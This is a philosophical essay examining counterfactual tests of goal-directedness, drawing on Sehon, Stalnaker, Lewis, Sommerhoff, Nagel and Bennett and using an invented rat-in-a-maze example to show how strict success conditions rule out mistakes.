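# Counterfactual tests of goal-directedness and the problem of mistakes

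## What does a counterfactual test of goal-directedness ask?

Behaviour is goal-directed when it aims at bringing about some outcome, whether or not the outcome follows. A counterfactual test of goal-directedness is a way of deciding whether behaviour has a goal, and what that goal is, by considering what the agent would have done in a different situation. Philosophers of action use such tests to separate what people do on purpose from what merely happens to them. Philosophers of biology have tried applying them to animals and machines, and similar ideas appear in agent foundations, where researchers look for mathematical accounts of what an agent is.

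Actual success is a poor guide to whether behaviour is goal-directed, though it would make a simpler test. A stone that comes loose on a hillside rolls to the valley floor nearly every time, and nobody supposes that it was trying to get there. Anything can have a perfect record if we are free to choose its goal to match whatever happens. In *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, the philosopher Scott Sehon (2008) gives the extreme example of a rock credited with a single desire, to follow the laws of physics. The rock never fails, but Sehon still denies that it is an agent, because it is unclear why that goal would be of value to a rock, and because he thinks an agent needs a complex set of goals.

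An agent can also have a goal without achieving it. Someone who searches the whole house for her passport and finds nothing was still trying to find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) describes one reading of "trying" on which a person who tried to turn on the light did, roughly, something directed at turning it on, whether or not the light came on. Even a person who does not know that her arm is paralysed can try to move it. Simple creatures have aims in this sense too. The same entry borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider walking across a table, whose leg movements have the purpose of taking it from one place to another. The movements had that purpose even if a draught blows the spider off halfway.

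So the same outcome can occur with or without a goal, and the same goal can end in success or failure. Adding that the outcome must be good for the agent does not help much. Sehon imagines blushing when someone tells an embarrassing story about him. Even if a red face happens to serve some purpose he values on this one occasion, he does not blush for that purpose, since he would have blushed just the same if a red face had been of no use to him. To see that, we have to consider a situation slightly different from the actual one.

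Sehon's 2016 book on free will and action contains the basic form of the counterfactual test, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If an agent directs behaviour B at a goal G, then, other things equal, she would have done a different behaviour C if achieving G in her circumstances had required it. The test is part of a larger theory, in which we accept the explanation that makes the best rational sense of the agent, but it can be considered separately.

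Sehon has a homely illustration. Josephine, who is ten, is about to run outside to play when her father tells her that she needs shoes and that they are upstairs. She goes upstairs. We say that she went to get her shoes, and we also accept various claims about what she would otherwise have done: had she believed that the shoes were in the kitchen, she would have gone to the kitchen, and had she believed that she was already wearing them, she would have gone straight out. (These conditionals concern where Josephine believes her shoes to be. The basic form concerns what getting them would really require. As long as she is right about the shoes, the two come to the same thing.)

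The same method helps to choose between two goals that fit what the agent did. According to Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Sehon finds out whether a person acted for the sake of X or Y by asking whether she would still have done it if the action had served X and harmed Y. Joan walks to the kitchen, where there is wine and, let us suppose, a telephone. If she would have gone even with the telephone out of order, and would have stayed in her chair if the wine had been in the living room, the wine is the better explanation.

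The basic form runs from the goal to the conditional: *if* the behaviour has this goal, *then* the agent would have acted differently. A false conditional therefore counts against the goal, while a true one is evidence for it but not proof. The phrase "other things equal" excuses the agent from doing C when something else has changed or interfered. The basic form leaves open how much the phrase excuses, which matters a good deal.

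Philosophers have long defined tendencies in this way. They call a glass fragile, for example, if it would break if someone dropped it, so a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) lists similar analyses of causation, ability and knowledge, and adds that nearly all of them have met with counterexamples and needed repair. A counterfactual analysis of goal-directedness will probably need repair too.

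### How to evaluate a "would have"

The wine was in the kitchen, so nobody can observe whether Joan would have stayed in her chair if it had been somewhere else. A statement about what would have happened if something had been different is called a counterfactual conditional. The standard account of when such a statement is true comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who developed it at roughly the same time.

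Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, begins with a recipe for deciding whether to believe a conditional. Add the "if" part to what you already believe. Make whatever adjustments you need to keep your beliefs consistent. Then see whether the "then" part holds. To turn this into an account of truth, he replaces the stock of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things could have been. "If A, then B" is true when B is true in the world where A holds and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. In his notation a function *f* takes the "if" part A and the starting world α and selects a world, and

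A > B is true in α when B is true in *f*(A, α).

The function must select a world where A is true. If A is already true in the starting world, the function must select that world, because no other world resembles it as closely.

Lewis's version is similar to Stalnaker's. *Counterfactuals* (Arregui, 2025) starts from the opening sentence of Lewis's 1973 book, which says that kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails. Lewis takes this to be about the worlds most like ours in which kangaroos have no tails, so a world where they also have enormous feet is irrelevant. The main difference is that Stalnaker's function picks out one world, whereas Lewis allows several to tie for nearest, in which case the "then" part must hold in all of them.

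Neither account requires the "then" part to hold in *every* world where the "if" part does. Stalnaker shows why with a match. It may well be true that this match would light if I struck it, but it doesn't follow that it would light if I had soaked it in water overnight and then struck it. If the first conditional were about every possible striking, the soaked match would make it false. It is about only the nearest strikings, in which the match is as dry as it actually is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a longer example. If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race; if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would have lost; if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg and my opponents were snails, I would have won. Each added detail takes us further from the actual world and can change the answer.

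On a rival analysis, a conditional does concern every world within some range. Its modern defenders hold that the conversation determines the range, and that worlds with soaked matches or racing snails usually fall outside it until someone mentions them. On either view, an ordinary "would have" is not a claim about all possibilities.

A *circumstance* is any way the agent's situation is or could have been, including what its senses tell it. A *correct response* is an action open to the agent that would in fact bring about the goal in that circumstance. The claim that Josephine would have gone to the kitchen had her shoes been there concerns only the nearest circumstances in which the shoes are in the kitchen, presumably ones where her father tells her so. It doesn't cover circumstances where the shoes are in the kitchen but her father is wrong about where they are. The *strict condition*,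 that an agent would give a correct response in every circumstance where one exists, is much stronger than the basic form.

The formal theory does not settle which circumstances are nearest, and the answer is not always obvious. Stalnaker concedes that "minimal difference" is vague and that its application depends largely on practical considerations. A well-known pair of sentences from the philosopher W. V. Quine, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines Caesar in charge during the Korean War, using the atom bomb in one sentence and catapults in the other. If we are discussing his ruthlessness, we hold that fixed and give him modern weapons, but if we are discussing his choice of weaponry, we let him keep the catapults. Anyone who applies a counterfactual test to an agent must also choose what to hold fixed.

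### Three ways to go wrong

The agents discussed so far have mostly known what they were doing, but real agents make mistakes. It is useful to sort these mistakes by their source.

*Misperception* is acting on false or missing information about the circumstance. For example, Josephine goes upstairs to get her shoes because her father told her they were there, but her brother has carried them down to the kitchen. The term covers mistakes caused by a bad memory or a wrong tip, as well as mistakes of the senses.

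*Miscalculation* is choosing the wrong means despite using correct information. For example, a man knows that his train leaves at 10:05 and that the walk to the station takes 25 minutes, but he subtracts incorrectly, sets off at 9:50 and misses the train.

A *slip* occurs when someone chooses the right means but carries it out wrongly. For example, a woman in a lift wants the third floor and knows which button is which, but presses the one for the fourth. Sehon mentions a more extreme case, a voter who has firmly decided on the Democrat but whose arm twitches and marks the Republican. One might doubt that the twitch is something the voter does at all, whereas the woman certainly pressed a button.

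In the first two cases, and in the lift, the person's goal is clear, but how the basic form applies is less clear. Catching the train required leaving by 9:40, so the "if" part of the conditional is true. By Stalnaker's rule, the nearest circumstance is then the actual one, in which the man was still at home at 9:40. Either "other things equal" covers his bad arithmetic, or the conditional is false and, by this test, he was not trying to catch the train.

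### A rat in a four-armed maze

Everyday cases are hard to compare because they leave so much unspecified. An invented example with definite numbers makes it easier to see what different conditions require.

A hungry rat enters a maze with four arms. Food lies at the end of one arm, and each arm is equally likely to hold it. The rat cannot see or smell the food from the centre, but each arm has a lamp, and one lamp comes on in each trial. In 90% of trials, the lit arm holds the food. In the other 10%, the next arm round is lit, so food in arm 1 goes with a light in arm 2, and food in arm 4 with a light in arm 1. The rat goes to the lit arm if it is arm 1, 2 or 3. When arm 4 is lit, the rat sets off for arm 4 but takes a wrong turn into arm 3.

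There are then eight circumstances, because the food can be in any of four places and the lamp can be truthful or misleading. Each circumstance with a truthful lamp has a probability of 22.5% (a quarter of 90%), and each with a misleading lamp has a probability of 2.5% (a quarter of 10%).

| Food in | Lamp | Light in | Rat ends up in | Finds food? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | truthful | arm 1 | arm 1 | yes | 22.5% |
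| Arm 1 | misleading | arm 2 | arm 2 | no | 2.5% |
| Arm 2 | truthful | arm 2 | arm 2 | yes | 22.5% |
| Arm 2 | misleading | arm 3 | arm 3 | no | 2.5% |
| Arm 3 | truthful | arm 3 | arm 3 | yes | 22.5% |
| Arm 3 | misleading | arm 4 | arm 3 | yes | 2.5% |
| Arm 4 | truthful | arm 4 | arm 3 | no | 22.5% |
| Arm 4 | misleading | arm 1 | arm 1 | no | 2.5% |

A misleading lamp makes the rat misperceive where the food is. The wrong turn, as described, is a slip, but a rat that had the right information and miscalculated which corridor leads to arm 4 would produce the same table. In the sixth row the two errors cancel, because the lamp makes the rat head for the wrong arm but the wrong turn takes it to the right one, where it eats.

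To read a counterfactual off the table, we start from the actual row and find the nearest row where the "if" part holds. For example, if the food is in arm 1, the lamp is truthful and the rat is in arm 1, we can ask whether the rat would have gone to arm 2 had the food been there. The smallest change moves the food and leaves the lamp truthful. This gives the third row, where the rat does go to arm 2. We can ask the same question starting from the second row, where the food is in arm 1 but the misleading light and the rat are in arm 2. If we hold fixed that the lamp misleads, moving the food to arm 2 moves the light to arm 3 and the rat follows it, so the answer is no. If we instead hold fixed which lamp is on, the light stays in arm 2 and becomes truthful, so the answer is yes, although the rat does exactly what it did before.

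## Why does demanding the right response in every circumstance rule out mistakes?

Whether the rat would have gone to arm 2 if the food had been there can depend on what we hold fixed about the lamp. One way to avoid this is to check every row of the table, not just the nearest. If the rat reaches the food wherever it is and whatever the lamp does, the answer is yes whichever row is nearest.

Another reason to check many circumstances is that a few right responses may have a simpler explanation than a goal. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, imagines an animal that seems to avoid leopards. Whenever it meets a certain smell, it makes certain movements. The smell usually comes from leopards, and the movements usually take the animal out of their reach. A fixed link between the smell and the movements is enough to explain this behavior. To test whether the animal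 aims to escape leopards, Bennett would give it other signs of them and put it in places where only different movements would save it. Each new situation in which the animal still gets away makes the fixed link a worse explanation.

A stronger test would require the animal to get away in every situation. Several mid-twentieth-century philosophers and scientists came close to requiring this when they tried to define goal-directedness by outward behaviour, so that one definition would cover people, animals and machines. They differed over which circumstances mattered and how much success to expect.

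### The classic definitions

The earliest of these definitions is the least strict. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the behaving thing reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock, though it was made for a purpose, does not, because its movement has no particular final condition.

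Rosenblueth and his co-authors then single out purposeful behaviour that works by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the thing does next. For example, a machine that follows a moving light turns left when the light is to its left, and turns less sharply as the gap closes. Such a machine can still fail. If it overshoots badly, it receives a stronger signal in the opposite direction and overshoots by more, and its swings grow until it misses the light. They compare this machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to drink a glass of water. His hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears his mouth, and the water spills. They conclude that he had a purpose but did not fulfil it.

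This account requires neither the right response across a range of possible circumstances nor success in the actual one. It deals less easily with errors that the agent gets no signal about. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow hold that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need some signals from the goal at some time. They also mention a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for any signal to correct the strike on the way, so its signals must have come earlier. The rat in the maze gets no signals from the food, only from a lamp that usually lights the arm with the food. When the lamp lights the wrong arm, the rat can only reduce its distance from that arm.

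In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff gave a more exact definition, of what he called directive correlation. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That*, restate it with five variables and the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant:

- D is the set of disturbances, such as the angle at which the bird comes, the hunter's posture and the wind.
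- S is what happens in the rest of the system, here the bird and the gun.
- R is what happens in the regulator, here the hunter's brain.
- Z is the set of all possible outcomes.
- G is the set of good outcomes, those in which the shot hits the bird.

Sommerhoff's name for D was the "coenetic variable", meaning roughly a common cause. The bird's angle affects both where the bird will be and, because the hunter sees it, where he aims. When these two effects fit together, the shot hits. Conant and Ashby accordingly call R a good regulator if and only if the outcome is in G for *all* values of D. If φ gives the state of the system for each disturbance, ρ gives the regulator's response to it, and ψ gives the outcome of the two together, the requirement is that

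for every d in D, ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) is in G.

Sommerhoff's own definition also requires that responses mismatched to the situation fail to produce the goal. For example, the aim that would hit a bird coming from the left must miss one coming from the right. This excludes cases where any response would have worked. A hunter with a net the size of the field would catch the bird wherever he threw it, so we couldn't tell from his success whether he was responding to the bird.

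The "for all" covers only the disturbances in a set D, which someone has to specify. A hunter who always misses birds from the left may still qualify if D contains only birds from the right. But the definition requires success for every disturbance in D, and D must include the disturbance that actually occurs. So if the hunter misses, his shot was not directively correlated with the bird's flight.

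In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), R. B. Braithwaite started with the circumstances in which a system, from its present state, would reach the goal, rather than choosing a set of circumstances and requiring success in all of them. He called this collection the system's "variancy". A system is plastic with respect to the goal if its variancy has more than one member. Plasticity in this sense requires a variety of circumstances, but not necessarily a variety of means.

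The rat finds the food in four of the eight rows, so its variancy has four members and the rat counts as plastic. Its failures don't refute this, because they fall outside the variancy. But for Braithwaite, it is reasonable to explain behaviour by its goal when we have grounds to expect that the actual conditions will lie within the variancy. When the food is in arm 4 and the lamp is truthful, the conditions lie outside it. The rat still has a plastic capacity to reach food, but this capacity doesn't explain why it is now walking into arm 3.

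Ernest Nagel's definition has probably influenced later discussions the most. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), he calls a system directively organised if, when a change in one part would by itself take the whole out of some state G, the other parts change so as to keep or restore G. According to Patrick Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (2012), Nagel thought the approach of Sommerhoff and of Wiener's group was the most reasonable one available, and he defended a version of it again in 1977.

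Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives the example of mammals keeping the share of water in their blood near 90%. When the share rises, the kidneys take more water out, and when it falls, the muscles release more water into the blood. To see how these changes compensate, suppose that an animal has 100 units of blood, of which 90 are water.

- The animal drinks, which adds 10 units of water. The share rises to 100 out of 110, or 90.9%. The kidneys remove 10 units and bring it back to 90%.
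- The animal sweats, which removes 10 units. The share falls to 80 out of 90, or 88.9%. The muscles release 10 units and bring it back to 90%.
- The animal loses 50 units, but the muscles can spare only 30. The share falls to 40 out of 50, or 80%, and recovers only to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%.

In the third case the disturbance is too large for the system to correct. Nagel allows for this by requiring compensation only "within limits". His definition, like Sommerhoff's, therefore covers a stated range and requires success within it. Bedau describes a somewhat gentler standard, on which a system may hover around its goal state or approach it gradually. This standard suits blood and thermostats but is less useful for a goal that the agent either achieves or doesn't, such as a rat's goal of reaching the arm of a maze that contains food.

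The idea of compensation applies less naturally to single actions than to steady states. It is easy to see what an organism compensates for when it holds its temperature steady, or what a helmsman compensates for when he keeps correcting a boat's course. Grigore (2025), who applies the idea to merely possible threats as well as actual ones, admits that it takes some imagination to see turning on the lights as compensation.

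Nagel also worried that his definition might be too broad. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from whichever side we push it, but nobody thinks that the marble and the bowl have a goal. He therefore added that the variables governing the system must be independent, so that the laws of nature alone don't tie the disturbance to the correction. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. If we disconnect the governor from the engine, any speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the two match because of how somebody built the machine. Bedau objects that bowls are no different, since a marble in a shattered bowl doesn't return to the middle either. Whoever is right, the marble is a problem for anyone who wants to recognise goals by reliable success, because within its limits it always returns to the bottom.

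In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor held that to explain behaviour by a goal is to bring it under a special kind of law, on which the fact that the goal requires some behaviour is sufficient for that behaviour to occur. Bennett's version is easier to apply. He calls an animal "A/G" if it is so placed and so built that, if it soon does A, it will shortly afterwards reach G. An animal is killing/eating, for instance, if killing would lead to eating. The animal has G as a goal only if, for *any* action *a* within its physical competence, it does *a* whenever it is *a*/G. An animal with the goal of eating will kill when killing would lead to eating and climb when climbing would.

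Under this law, an animal does the right thing in every circumstance unless it is physically unable to, so the law rules out an animal that could do the right thing but doesn't.

### The strict condition

As Bennett states it, the law has a minor defect. If killing and climbing would each lead to eating, the animal is both killing/eating and climbing/eating, and it seems to have to do both. The strict condition avoids this by asking for any one correct response. Let C be the set of all the circumstances that the agent is or could be in. For each circumstance *c*, let K(*c*) be the set of correct responses, and let *b*(*c*) be what the agent does or would do. The agent meets the strict condition for a goal when

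for every *c* in C, if K(*c*) is not empty, then *b*(*c*) is in K(*c*).

Suppose an agent has a goal only if it would do the right thing in every circumstance where there is a right thing to do. Then a single such circumstance in which it would do the wrong thing shows that it doesn't have the goal, even if that circumstance is very unlikely or never arises. The actual circumstance is also included, so one actual mistake is enough to show that the agent doesn't have the goal.

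The strict condition makes mistakes in pursuit of a goal impossible. An agent makes such a mistake when it is pursuing the goal but does something wrong where there was something right to do. Under the strict condition, doing something wrong in that situation means that the agent isn't pursuing the goal. The man who subtracted wrongly and set off at 9:50 could have caught his train by leaving at 9:40, so the condition implies that he wasn't trying to catch it. The woman in the lift could have pressed the button for the third floor, so it also implies that she didn't want to go there.

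This problem seems to remain even though *b* describes an agent at a particular time. At breakfast, when he would still have done the sum correctly, the man may have had the goal of catching his train. But then he lost the goal when he got the sum wrong, and presumably regained it when he noticed his error. If he wasn't trying to catch the train on his way to the platform, it is hard to see why he would be annoyed when he got there.

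Demanding the right response in every circumstance rules out bad luck as well as mistakes. A driver might take the faster of two roads to a hospital, only for a tree to fall across it just ahead of her. The slower road would have got her there. Her choice was sensible, but it was not a correct response because it failed. Oderberg, in *What is Life*, distinguishes mistakes from mere failures and offers the capacity to make mistakes as a practical test of whether something is alive. If he is right, every living thing would respond wrongly in some circumstance where a right response was available. Under the strict condition, no living thing would then count as having the goals it can make mistakes in pursuing.

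The same argument applies to any failure within C even if we restrict C to Sommerhoff's set of disturbances or to the range inside Nagel's limits. Restricting C helps only if it excludes the mistakes, and whether there is a principled way to do that is a separate question.

### What the rat would have to do

In the maze, the food is always at the end of some arm and the rat can enter any arm, so each of the eight circumstances has exactly one correct response. The rat responds correctly in four of them, which together have a probability of 70%. Under the strict condition, an error in any one of the other four is enough to show that the rat is not looking for food, even though three of them have a probability of only 2.5% each.

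Suppose the food is in arm 1 today, the lamp signals correctly, and the rat runs to arm 1 and eats. The rat perceived, chose and moved correctly. The strict condition still implies that it was not after the food, because it would have taken a wrong turn if the food had been in arm 4.

If we cure the rat of its wrong turn, it always reaches the lit arm and finds the food in 90% of trials, but it still succeeds in four of the eight circumstances. It gains the one where the food is in arm 4 and the lamp is correct, and it loses the one where the food is in arm 3 and its two errors used to cancel. We can see why by grouping the circumstances by which lamp is on.

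| Light in | Food is in, if the lamp is truthful | Food is in, if the lamp misleads | Original rat ends up in | Cured rat ends up in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | arm 1 | arm 4 | arm 1 | arm 1 |
| Arm 2 | arm 2 | arm 1 | arm 2 | arm 2 |
| Arm 3 | arm 3 | arm 2 | arm 3 | arm 3 |
| Arm 4 | arm 4 | arm 3 | arm 3 | arm 4 |

Each light appears in two circumstances that have different correct responses, and from the centre of the maze the rat can't tell the two apart. If it always responds to a given light in the same way, it can be right in at most one circumstance of each pair, or four of the eight. The original rat, which makes a wrong turn, already gets four right. A rat that has only the lamp to go by can't meet the strict condition, however careful or intelligent it is.

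The condition is also too lenient in individual circumstances. When the food is in arm 3 and the lamp misleads, the original rat eats only because its two errors cancel. This counts as a success because K(*c*) contains arm 3 and the rat ends up there. The cured rat, which makes one error fewer, misses the food. A condition that depends only on whether the response brings about the goal cannot distinguish reaching the food by following good information from reaching it because two errors happen to cancel.

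Bennett has a more general version of the objection from error. He claims that no actual animal will do whatever would bring it a given goal. To prove this for any animal and goal, he would arrange things so that the animal could achieve the goal only by lying down and getting up again three times without a pause. The animal is able to do this, but it won't unless somebody finds a way to inform it of the arrangement. For our rat, we could put the food behind a door that opens only after the rat does this.

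This is stronger than observing that animals sometimes make mistakes. An animal that had never made one would still fail the test, because Bennett's arrangement would be one of the circumstances in C. His case concerns missing information, a kind of misperception, and his remedy is to replace the fact about what would bring the animal its goal with the animal's information about that fact. The remedy isn't meant for the rat's wrong turn, which happens even when the rat has good information.

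### A cat at an empty mousehole

Sometimes an agent fails because nothing it could have done would have worked. In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), Israel Scheffler raised a difficulty of this kind for the feedback account. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, waiting for a mouse, but the hole is empty. Rosenblueth and his co-authors define a purpose by a final condition that relates the behaving thing to another object or event, and they hold that signals from the goal direct the behaviour. In this case there is no mouse for the cat to be related to or to receive signals from. We still want to say that the cat is waiting for a mouse, and for the same reason as a cat at an occupied hole.

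The strict condition seems to handle this case better because it requires a correct response only in circumstances where one exists. If there are no mice the cat could reach, K(*c*) is empty, and the cat can't violate the condition by waiting. Likewise, if we add trials with no food in any arm, they don't count against the rat, whatever the lamp does and wherever the rat goes.

But the clause covers only cases where there is no mouse at all. Suppose the cat is crouching at an empty mousehole while the mouse is behind the stove. The correct response is now to go to the stove, and the cat doesn't, so by the strict condition it is not after a mouse. Yet the situation may look and smell exactly the same to the cat as when there is no mouse, and it behaves the same way. It would be odd if the cat's having a goal depended on whether there was a mouse elsewhere in the kitchen.

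Where the clause does apply, it is too permissive. On an evening without mice, a cat that sleeps meets the condition as well as a cat that waits at the hole. Only circumstances with mice to catch can distinguish the two. This may be acceptable for cats, because such circumstances are easy to imagine, but it is harder to accept for goals that nobody could ever achieve. People have tried to build perpetual motion machines and to square the circle with ruler and compass. For these goals K(*c*) is empty in every circumstance, so the condition requires nothing, and even a stone rolling down a hill meets it.

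If meeting the condition were enough for having a goal, the stone would be trying to square the circle, since there is no correct response for it to fail to give. We can prevent this by requiring that a correct response exist in at least one circumstance. But then an amateur geometer who spends his retirement on the problem would not be trying to solve it either. The added clause therefore excludes failures at impossible tasks from the strict condition, but does not settle what the agent was aiming at in those cases.

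### Could the strict condition describe an ideal?

A defender of the strict condition might accept all of this and reply that the condition is an idealization. Physicists describe frictionless planes and pendulums that swing forever, and no one rejects mechanics because real pendulums slow down. Perhaps the strict condition similarly describes a perfect pursuer of a goal, and we attribute the goal to real agents because they behave almost like one.

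Demanding the right response in every circumstance has some merit, at least in engineering. Conant and Ashby distinguish between regulation that responds to errors and regulation that responds to their causes. A cow has a centre in its brain that generates more heat when its blood cools, but this kind of control can never be perfect because the blood has to cool first. The cow also has nerves in its skin that sense cold air and set off the correction before the blood has cooled. In an experiment that Conant and Ashby describe, a sensitive thermometer in the brain of an animal in an icy draught shows the temperature rising without first falling. Regulation by causes could in principle leave no variation in the outcome. Perfect control is therefore a sensible ideal, and it helps to explain why one mechanism is better than another.

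An ideal of this kind measures how well something regulates, but not whether it regulates at all. A cow that had to rely on its slower mechanism would still regulate its temperature, though less well. The strict condition was supposed to identify which agents have a goal, so we need to know how far an agent can fall short of the ideal before it no longer has the goal. Mechanics can explain that a real pendulum departs from the frictionless one because the air and the pivot slow it down. A comparable account of agents would have to explain which departures are mistakes and which show that the agent was doing something else, but that is what we wanted the test to determine.

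"Close to the ideal" also needs a measure, and the obvious ones give strange results. By the number of circumstances in which they succeed, the original rat and the cured rat are equally far from perfection, although the original rat finds the food in 70% of trials and the cured rat in 90%. Conant and Ashby use entropy, which measures how widely the outcomes are scattered, and define successful regulation as minimizing it. If we count only food and no food as outcomes, the original rat's entropy is about 0.88 bits and the cured rat's about 0.47. A rat that never found food would score zero, the best possible score, because its outcomes would not vary.

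A more serious problem is that an agent can be close to several ideals at once. The original rat ends up in the lit arm in six of the eight circumstances, so by that count it is a better seeker of light than of food. It stays out of arm 4 in all eight, so the ideal it fits best is a perfect avoider of arm 4, and under that description its one slip no longer counts as a mistake. Bedau notices the same difficulty in definitions based on plasticity and persistence. A defective system will often return reliably to the wrong state, which then counts as its goal under these definitions. By this standard, kidneys and muscles that kept an animal's blood at 80% water would be successfully pursuing a goal of 80%, not malfunctioning.

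The defender could instead treat the strict condition as a norm that an agent with the goal ought to meet but usually doesn't. A norm can be extremely demanding and still apply. Gabor (2024), in *Deontic Intentionality*, argues that we ought to believe a proposition if and only if it is true, though he recognises that some truths are useless to us and that we have no evidence for others. Nobody comes close to meeting that norm. If Gabor is right, it still applies to us, and this is why a false belief is a mistake.

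Understood this way, the strict condition allows for mistakes and helps define them, since a mistake is a departure from what the goal calls for. But a norm applies to an agent only if the agent has the relevant goal. The rat that ended up in arm 3 should have gone to arm 4 if it was looking for food, but it made no mistake if it was trying to stay out of arm 4.

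## Is it enough to succeed nearby, normally or most of the time?

The strict condition requires an agent with a goal to succeed in every circumstance. The easiest way to allow for mistakes is to still require success, but in fewer circumstances. Perhaps the agent needs to succeed only in the circumstances closest to its own, or when conditions are normal, or in a large enough share of cases.

### The nearest circumstances

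A natural first step is to require success only in nearby circumstances, since ordinary counterfactuals already concern only the nearest ones. This excludes some far-fetched failures, such as that of Bennett's animal, which could reach its goal only by lying down and getting up three times. In circumstances close to the actual one, no experimenter has set up such a requirement.

The rat, however, fails in nearby circumstances too. Suppose the food is in arm 1, the lamp is accurate and the rat eats. The smallest changes that move the food put it in arm 2, 3 or 4 and keep the lamp accurate. The rat finds the food in arms 2 and 3 but not in arm 4, because of its wrong turn. That circumstance is as near as the other two and, at 22.5%, just as probable. So the rat fails the test even on a day when it eats. When the food is actually in arm 4, the rat fails more directly, since no circumstance is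 nearer than the actual one.

We could narrow the test to small changes, such as moving the food a few inches along arm 1. The rat passes this test, but so does a rat that runs to arm 1 every day out of habit. A test limited to changes small enough to exclude the mistake may therefore reveal nothing about the rat's goal.

Success nearby can also be a fluke. Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, adapts an example from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman in which a concrete block withstands any sledgehammer blow except one of exactly the right force on exactly the right spot, which is almost impossible to deliver. By a freak coincidence, though, any blow in the next two seconds would land on that spot with that force. The block would shatter if someone struck it then, but we wouldn't say that it is disposed to shatter when struck.

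Something similar could happen with a rat that wanders aimlessly through the maze. Today the keeper has shut every arm except the one with the food, and he would have done the same wherever the food was. The rat therefore reaches the food in all the nearest circumstances, although it isn't looking for it. Tomorrow, with the doors open, it will find the food about a quarter of the time.

### Masks, finks and normal conditions

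Philosophers have had similar trouble defining *dispositions*, such as the fragility of a glass, by what a thing would do in certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the standard counterexamples, including masks and finks.

A *mask* stops a disposition from showing without removing it. A glass in thick packing material would not break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile. A *fink* changes the disposition itself just as the test begins. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch a live wire and makes the wire dead in time. Until then the wire is live, although no current would flow if a conductor touched it. The device could also make a dead wire live when a conductor is about to touch it.

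Goals can fail to show in the same ways. A dog on a lead strains towards a rabbit but gets no closer, because the lead masks what the dog would otherwise do. A student plans to practise the piano this evening, but the sight of the piano always makes her drop the plan. She has the goal now, even though she wouldn't practise if the occasion came.

David Lewis proposed a repair that deals with finks, which is to ask what would happen if the thing kept, for long enough, the internal property that underlies its disposition. A live wire that kept its free electrons would conduct, even with Martin's device attached. But the repair doesn't help with masks, because the glass in its packing keeps the same structure throughout and still doesn't break.

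People tend to deal with masks by using the word "normally". He took the antidote, so the poison didn't kill him, but normally it would have. Sehon's phrase "other things equal" has a similar role in the basic form of the counterfactual test. It is hard to say what counts as normal.

"Normal" can't just mean "usual". Michael Fara's *Dispositions and Habituals* (2005) mentions wood that doesn't burn when heated in a vacuum chamber, which is an unusual condition. But it also gives everyday cases, such as someone who is disposed to fall asleep when tired but is kept awake by street noise. For people who live on noisy streets, that noise is usual, yet they can still have the disposition.

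"Normal" also can't mean "normal for things with this disposition". Kroll, following Fara, points out that conditions are normal in this sense when the thing would do what it is disposed to do in them, so the analysis amounts to the claim that the thing would do M in conditions where it would do M. Applied to goals, this would make normal conditions the ones in which the agent makes no mistake. The rat does find the food in those conditions, but the same reasoning would allow that a stone is trying to reach the top of the hill and has so far met only abnormal conditions.

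Fara's own account uses *habituals* instead of conditionals. These are sentences such as "Mary smokes when she gets home from work", which can be true even if Mary sometimes skips an evening. On his view, a habitual is true when every exception to it is permissible, and a thing is disposed to do M when C if it has some internal property in virtue of which it does M when C.

Yli-Vakkuri (2010) argues in *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions* that this changes little, though it looks promising for an agent that makes mistakes. If every case in which Mary comes home and doesn't smoke is a permissible exception, then in every case that isn't a permissible exception, Mary smokes if she comes home. The two claims are equivalent, and the second is an "other things equal" clause, so we still need to know which exceptions are permissible. Leaving habituals unanalysed doesn't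 avoid the question either. If Mary's roommates took her cigarettes away every time she got home, she would still be disposed to smoke then, but it would no longer be true that she smokes when she gets home.

"The rat goes to the food when it is hungry" sounds like a true habitual, a statement that allows some exceptions. We can call the rat's arrival in arm 3 a slip only if we already know that it was heading somewhere else. So if we say the permissible exceptions are the times when the rat slipped or a lamp misled it, we are assuming that we know where it was heading.

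A more independent proposal is to excuse only interference from outside the agent. This would excuse the failures due to the lamp, which is external to the rat roughly as the packing is external to the glass. It wouldn't obviously excuse the wrong turn, which comes from the rat. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask or a fink can be internal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sungho Choi's example of a thing with the same microstructure as a fragile glass and an additional internal property that would make it lose that structure if struck. Choi denies that this thing is fragile, while several other philosophers hold that internal finks are possible. If Choi is right and goals work like fragility, a rat with a built-in tendency to turn wrongly would have no disposition to reach food in arm 4. If internal finks are possible, we need a way to tell which parts of the rat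 interfere with its search and which are just part of how it behaves.

Kroll concludes that we should explain dispositions by directedness, not the other way round. On his view, when something activates a disposition, either the result follows at once or a process begins that is directed at that result and would produce it if uninterrupted. He thinks we can speak of interruption because the process has an end it can fall short of. This may be a good account of fragility, but it can't serve as a test of goal-directedness, because it assumes we already know what a process is directed at.

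### Behaviour that happens because it tends to work

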